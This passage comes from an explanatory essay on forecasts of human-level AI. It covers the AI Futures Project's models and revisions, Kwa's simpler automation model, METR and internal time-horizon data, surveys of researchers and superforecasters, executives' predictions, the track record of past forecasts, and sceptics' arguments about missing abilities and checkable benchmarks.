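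The original method used time horizons. The forecaster decides what horizon an automated coder needs, and the model extends the relation between horizon and effective compute until it reaches that level. But nobody knows the right horizon. Lifland required 125 years in the December 2025 version, while Kokotajlo chose one year, at 80% success, in April 2026. Those choices are seven doublings apart, or 31 months at Lifland's doubling time.

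They also expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40. Kokotajlo defends this with a simple picture in which people and AI both do better with more time. AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour, so people overtake it at some task length, and that length is the horizon. Once AI gains as much per hour as people do, people never overtake it, so the horizon is infinite.

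A physicist who commented on the model found infinite horizons implausible for any finite system. He pointed out that an engineer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and an ordinary exponential trend would reach that. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reasonable alternative. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that changing only the parameter for this disagreement could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. We can't tell from past horizon measurements which trend is right, because the two look alike until late.

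In August 2026 the group gave most weight to a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, a speed-up of 2. He also estimated that the gain doubled every five months and that the speed-up would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. His estimate of the current speed-up was largely a judgement. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey that April, while an experiment by METR, probably biased downwards, had found as little as 1.04. Starting from 1.04 delays the date by nearly two years, much less than the 21 years by which it varies with the shape of the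 horizon curve.

The third method uses revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring in, and the model calculates the corresponding effective compute. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company devotes to its customers.

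Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He chose his settings before working out the results. But he chose the settings for all three methods himself, and the group acknowledged that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### How the group's forecasts changed

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
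|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman AI researcher is the more advanced milestone, so the forecasts moved by more than the dates suggest.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April, the forecast dates moved earlier. New models had kept to the fast trend, and both forecasters shortened their doubling times, which had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for full automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6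 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier.

The group also checks events against its scenario *AI 2027*, which contains dated predictions of benchmark scores, revenue and other quantities. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff spans 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to be somewhat later, because they expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow. By July the pace looked more like 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. The scenario's worst quantitative miss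 was public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not risen. The scenario also described China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

In November, METR published a study of Anthropic that found progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August they had rated AI's speed-up of research as one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Such a large change in three months probably reflects uncertain measurement as well as faster progress. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

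They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 gives February 2027. If the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date is later.

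All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The February date also comes from only the few runs that passed the filter. Since the model gave so little probability to what happened, some of its assumptions may be wrong in those runs too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main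 result.

Press reports still repeat dates that the group has since replaced. For example, articles that give the early 2030s as the group's date for the automated coder are repeating Lifland's median from the December model. A note by Kokotajlo and colleagues on the *AI 2027* website adds to the confusion, because its link to their "latest forecasts" leads to those of January 2026.

### A simpler model

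Kwa built his own forecasting model in February 2026, partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. His has eight, and it leaves out time horizons. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do, from effective compute:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)ᵛ

C is the available computing power, S is the efficiency of the software, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The exponent v describes how readily better AI turns into more automation. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the midpoint, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 500,000 times as much effective compute. He assumes that software efficiency currently grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 500,000-fold increase would take about five years.

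The full model adds a feedback loop in which automation speeds up AI research. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so when half the tasks are automated, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining one, and when 99% are automated, a hundred times as much. The extra research improves S, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress is also slowed by weaker growth in computing power after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

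Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never automates the last of the work, and there is no separate term for AI's judgement about which research to pursue. Most of his simulations still have AI research producing 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035. A date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns, and he thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it. But the inputs are educated guesses, the exercise took him about 15 hours, and he saw no practical way to test the model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He assumed that in January 2026 AI multiplied research labour by between 1.33 and 2. The November estimate of 1.7 is for overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so it implies a larger gain in labour and would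 make his date earlier.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI does unusually well on this kind of work. Early in 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler. Each project would take one person weeks or months, and a programmer can test whether the result works. Most jobs also include work that can't be tested this way.

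Measurements inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, though this is rough because there are only two points for each month. By comparison, Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks was at least 16 hours in March. But the horizon in OpenAI's figures doubles about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. Researchers may also hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

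The results are worse at 80% success, where the same rough calculation has the horizon rising only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), makes this comparison in more detail and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so dates for reliable real work would be about 20 months later than the chart implies even if the gap stopped growing, and Naam thinks it is still growing.

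One likely cause is reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts towards whatever succeeded. Developers can easily apply it to code and mathematics, where a program checks each answer, but not to choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. In their November 2026 update of the time horizon, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

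Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models tasks that its employees actually do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends on how fast this kind of judgement improves. Some evidence suggests it is already good. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas will work, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research that influenced the AI Futures Project's August forecast. Those tasks, too, had answers the testers could check.

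## What experts and forecasters predict, and how past predictions fared

Most published dates for human-level AI are overall judgements rather than the output of a model. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys, standing panels and prediction websites, and the heads of AI companies give theirs in interviews. Forecasters using judgement can consider things that are hard to put into an equation, such as the messy work that benchmarks miss. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind a judgement, so they have to assess it by how the question was worded and how well the same people have predicted before.

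### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has four times surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the later ones covered six venues. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 18,500 working email addresses. They described the subject only vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they offered $50 for taking part, but only 15% responded. In December 2024 the response rate was 10%, which left 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.

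The table shows the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of machines doing every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 for tasks, and a later change to the code moved it by a year.)

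Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected to wait 45 years for machines that beat people at every task, and those surveyed eight years later expected to wait 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider choice of venues doesn't explain the change. Between those two surveys, respondents brought their overall date forward by 13 years, but their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

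The 2042 date is closer to earlier forecasts than the table suggests. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, got a median date between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 2075 for a 90% chance. Their milestone was easier to reach, since it required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

The combined curves also hide how strongly the wording affected individual answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw data from 2023. These are the median answers for each milestone and each form of the question:

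| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The typical date for a 50% chance was 2043, 2063, 2093 or well after 2073, depending on which question a researcher was given.

Adamczewski's summary combines the questions about tasks and occupations and uses the median curve instead of the average. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 that most reports quote, and he found that reports cite the figure for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. Combining the two sets of answers doesn't make them consistent, and he is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. But quoting 2047 alone leaves out the later dates that the same pool of researchers gave for occupations. The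 researchers also disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

The sample may be skewed in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did.

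The newest answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that opinion has changed since then. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The middle respondent expected it in about three to five years, though the poll's definition was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts used. Just over half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

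### Panels, websites and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, which makes changes in their views easier to interpret. Its panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026, the median year for AGI was 2047 among the superforecasters and 2050 among the experts. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance.

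Superforecasters used to expect much later dates. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters who gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The newer panel's answers imply roughly 40% by 2047, 23 years sooner, although the panels and definitions differ.

The public expects slower progress than experts or superforecasters do, at least towards a milestone short of human-level AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

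Metaculus lets anyone forecast and records each person's accuracy. The weaker of its two main AGI milestones, "weakly general AI", is a single system that passes a type of Turing test (imitating a person in conversation), does well on two written tests and learns an old video game. The stricter milestone also requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions and to pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it. In Metaculus's list of questions from July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stricter one. Since February, the weaker milestone's date had moved six months later, from February 2028, and the stricter one's had moved nine months earlier, from July 2033. These changes are small compared with those of the preceding years. In 2020 the site's forecasters put AGI about 50 years away, according to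 TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

Betting markets cover a narrower question. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and Polymarket's price implied a 9% chance by 2027. These prices depend on one company's progress and on each market's payout rules, and a trader confident about 2030 still has to lock up money for years to profit.

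### The heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Hassabis has quickly moved his estimate earlier. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away (2030 to 2035), and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or sooner. In October he gave 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed, but they agree that it moved earlier.

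Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast. In blog posts around 2010, his average date for human-level AI was 2028, and his most likely year was 2025. In late 2026, he gives better than even odds of "minimal" AGI before 2028, meaning AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. He expects matching the most exceptional human work to take longer.

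In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. A year later he still thought 2027 was possible. He also said AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI said in February 2026 that AI would reach human level at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026.

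These people see unreleased models, so their views reflect information that survey respondents don't have. But they also need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and an early date makes the investment look more urgent. Some of them are also trying to influence policy. Hassabis acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. These motives don't show that the dates are insincere, but they do make agreement among these people weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with nothing to gain.

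Investors have a similar interest. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ends his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". He didn't define the term, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so there will be no agreed way to tell whether he was right. Benaich does grade his own predictions. Of his ten from the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

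The leaders' short-range predictions have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims, and by September it had settled five. The only success was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, five is a very small sample, and the site looks for the most attention-grabbing claims.

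Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, takes a more favorable view of AI company leaders' predictions. He thinks anyone who had allowed six to 18 months for what those leaders promised in six would have done well. Stretching Hassabis's prediction of two to three years in the same way gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. This is only a rough guide, since Todd's rule comes from much shorter predictions.

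### Early predictions of human-level AI

The founders of AI research were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

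In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and that failed past predictions looked much like current ones.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. The data had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people who worked specifically on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they know more, but people are also more likely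 to join a field if they think it will soon succeed.

The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the faulty column. It is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it first seems, because people who expect human-level AI in a century have little reason to publish a date. Later forecasts also don't fit the pattern of human-level AI always being predicted twenty years away, since the expected wait in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18.

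### Recent predictions that were too late

Over the last few years, though, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they revised this to 2025, but according to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably already do it by then.

Todd compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Several of his comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

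| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
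| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Some of the later gain on FrontierMath may come from better questions, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in June 2026 that it had corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concluded from recent benchmark results that the institute's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

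Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve in which the odds of a correct answer, rather than the score itself, grow at a steady rate. Suppose a model scores 2% and the odds double every three months. The score is about 4% after three months, which looks like a gain of two points every three months. Someone who extends this in a straight line expects 18% after two years, but the curve reaches 84%.

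Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize type until about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems on its Millennium list.) The median in the 2023 survey was 2050, so researchers had pushed this forecast later while bringing their forecast for human-level AI earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were less pessimistic, but their median forecast still gave AI only a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. Todd gave 7%.

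In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth in three dimensions. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the result, which Todd thinks could take several years, and the institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication. If the claim fails, the 2054 forecast will remain open. But Todd's conclusion that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics doesn't depend on this result, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, many with computer-checked proofs. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025.

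Todd isn't a neutral judge. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people to work on risks from AI, and in March 2025 he published a case for AGI by 2030 that critics dismissed as company hype. He also sits on the panel whose forecasts he scores, and he chose which forecasts to include. A finding that everyone's forecasts were too slow, and that his were better than most, supports his earlier article. But he publishes his errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high, and most of the outcomes are easy to check.

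### From a record on benchmarks to a date

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI until their dates have passed, but the way they change can suggest bias. If forecasters are unbiased, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task has moved earlier in each of its three revisions. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be earlier too should move the date earlier now. Three revisions from changing samples are weak evidence, though, and the AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 before they moved earlier in 2026.

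Success on benchmarks has misled forecasters before. By the time Simon made his predictions, he and Newell had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a standard work on logic. The program was a real achievement, but other kinds of thinking did not follow as soon as he expected. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI was improving rapidly at reading medical images. Hospitals still employ radiologists, because reading images is only part of their job. The comparison with today's models has limits, since they cover a far wider range of work than those earlier systems did.

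Recent forecasters were also much more accurate about the wider economy than about AI's test scores. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The share of work done with AI's help was less than 50% higher than they expected, whereas FrontierMath scores reached the level Todd had forecast for 2030 more than three years early. The main exception is revenue, because customers spent far more on AI than forecasters expected and presumably got something useful for it.

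If AI reaches a benchmark sooner than experts forecast, how much earlier to expect human-level AI depends on what else they got wrong. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in about four years, and AGI to arrive in about 24. Suppose the first milestone takes one year instead. If the experts were wrong only about software tasks, and the remaining progress takes as long as they thought, AGI arrives three years earlier than they forecast, in 2047. If they overestimated every wait by the same factor of four, AGI arrives after six years, in 2032. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for an employee on real work, which is a reason not to move the date all the way to 2032. But the growth in revenue makes it hard to believe that the experts were wrong only about tests.

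## Arguments that human-level AI is further away

Most researchers who think human-level AI is further away accept that AI's test scores have risen faster than forecasters expected. Some think current systems entirely lack certain abilities, and that more computing power won't supply them. Others think the tests measure something much narrower than intellectual work, or that fast growth rarely lasts as long as forecasters assume.

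### Missing abilities

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. After that, it can use only those parameters and its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. If a colleague corrects a new employee on Monday, the employee will probably still remember the correction in March, but a model loses a correction once it drops out of the window, unless other software saves it and puts it back. Such models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn after training.

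Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla and has worked at OpenAI, gave this as one of his reasons for saying in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, listed the forecast among that year's setbacks for the field, along with GPT-5, which he thought came late and fell short. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that companies would be selling a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) marked this as too optimistic. He thinks language models will need a separate memory for past events, and probably parameters that keep updating.

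Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems mainly lack a model of the physical world and can't get one by predicting text. He estimates that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, assuming the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He wants systems to learn from video instead, by predicting what will happen in general terms and ignoring unpredictable detail.

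Hassabis also names continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as gaps, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. A list of gaps should delay a forecast more if researchers have to close each gap separately. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Suppose researchers have an even chance of solving each problem within five years, the chance is the same every year, and the problems are independent. They have a 1 in 64 chance of solving all six in five years, and the median time to solve them all is 16 years. If one advance solves several problems, the wait is much shorter. Language models got better at translation, programming and mathematics together, which suggests that the problems aren't independent. The essay also claims that language models have made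 no progress on any of the six, which is hard to defend for generalization or reliability.

The best reply to the argument about memory is that engineers can supply much of it from outside the model's parameters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar puzzle games. The testing software had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleting the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. However, notes and summaries may not be enough for a job that lasts years, because much of what people learn from practice is hard to write down.

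LeCun's comparison shows that text is a poor source of physical knowledge, but many intellectual jobs may need little of that knowledge. Besides reading, agents now learn by running programs during training and seeing what happens, so they can test causes and effects, at least inside a computer.

### The survey of 475 researchers

Critics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence that most researchers share these doubts. According to TechSpot, 76% of 475 researchers thought that adding computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey question was slightly broader and referred to "scaling up current AI approaches".

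The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots. About a fifth of the 475 were students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%, so the people who do most of the scaling were a small minority.

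The question was also about a method, not a date. A researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and expect someone to have that idea soon. In the Cybernews poll, 66% thought AGI was at most five years away, and just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% held both views.

One of the more specific views in the survey already looks doubtful. Of the respondents who answered about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Symbolic programs checked many of the proofs, but language models seem to have done most of the work of finding them.

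### Moravec's paradox and the four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks people expect human-level AI too soon because they misunderstand intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies, one of which is treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

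Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. Moravec noticed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People don't notice how complicated the older abilities are, because everyone has them.

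Mitchell also warns against judging what AI can do by the names researchers give to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Similarly, by 2021 models were beating people on a test of "reading comprehension", partly by using statistical shortcuts that let them find the answers without comprehending the text. The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so that software could have it without a body.

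Events since 2021 have weakened parts of Mitchell's argument. She listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and AI is now very good at it. Her examples of supposed first steps included Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and GPT-3, an ancestor of the systems that now write software and prove theorems. The comparison with the monkey fits Deep Blue much better than GPT-3. AI has also solved open problems, which shows that a system can do difficult intellectual work without a body.

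Moravec's paradox still holds for robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary American home, with its clutter, narrow gaps and steps. He wrote that nobody had plausibly shown one carrying a package from a van to the inside of a front door either, which he thinks a nine-year-old could do at a house she has never seen. He knew of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an old person out of bed or onto a toilet, even as its only task. He says the humanoid robots that dance and somersault in videos have practised those routines for exactly the floor and walls shown. Robot hands have improved very slowly, although suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles.

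Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. But a company whose robot could do these things would have strong reason to show it.

Driverless taxis have got further. Waymo, Google's service, operated in five major American cities in 2025 and plans to reach ten in 2026, but it still relies on people. Remote staff answer the cars' requests for help, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. When a power cut in December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

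Slow progress in robotics delays human-level AI as AI Impacts defines it, but has little effect on when AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which excludes physical work.

### Tests that reward what is easy to check

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI has arrived mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world.

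Tests of AI mostly leave out work whose quality takes months to judge, such as running a department, partly because scoring thousands of answers cheaply requires questions whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on checkable answers, so test scores can rise faster than ability at other work.

Marcus goes further in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), where he wrote that the premise that scaling would produce AGI had failed, after investors had put about half a trillion dollars into it. By December 2025 he was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He was right that scaling hadn't produced AGI by then, but this is weak evidence about how long AGI will take. GPT-5 disappointed some people, but its time horizon was close to METR's trend.

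The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that high scores come only from memorized answers, because an open problem has no published answer to memorize. They don't resolve the complaint about checking, since a proof is about the easiest difficult work to check. On messier work, the critics have better evidence, such as the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

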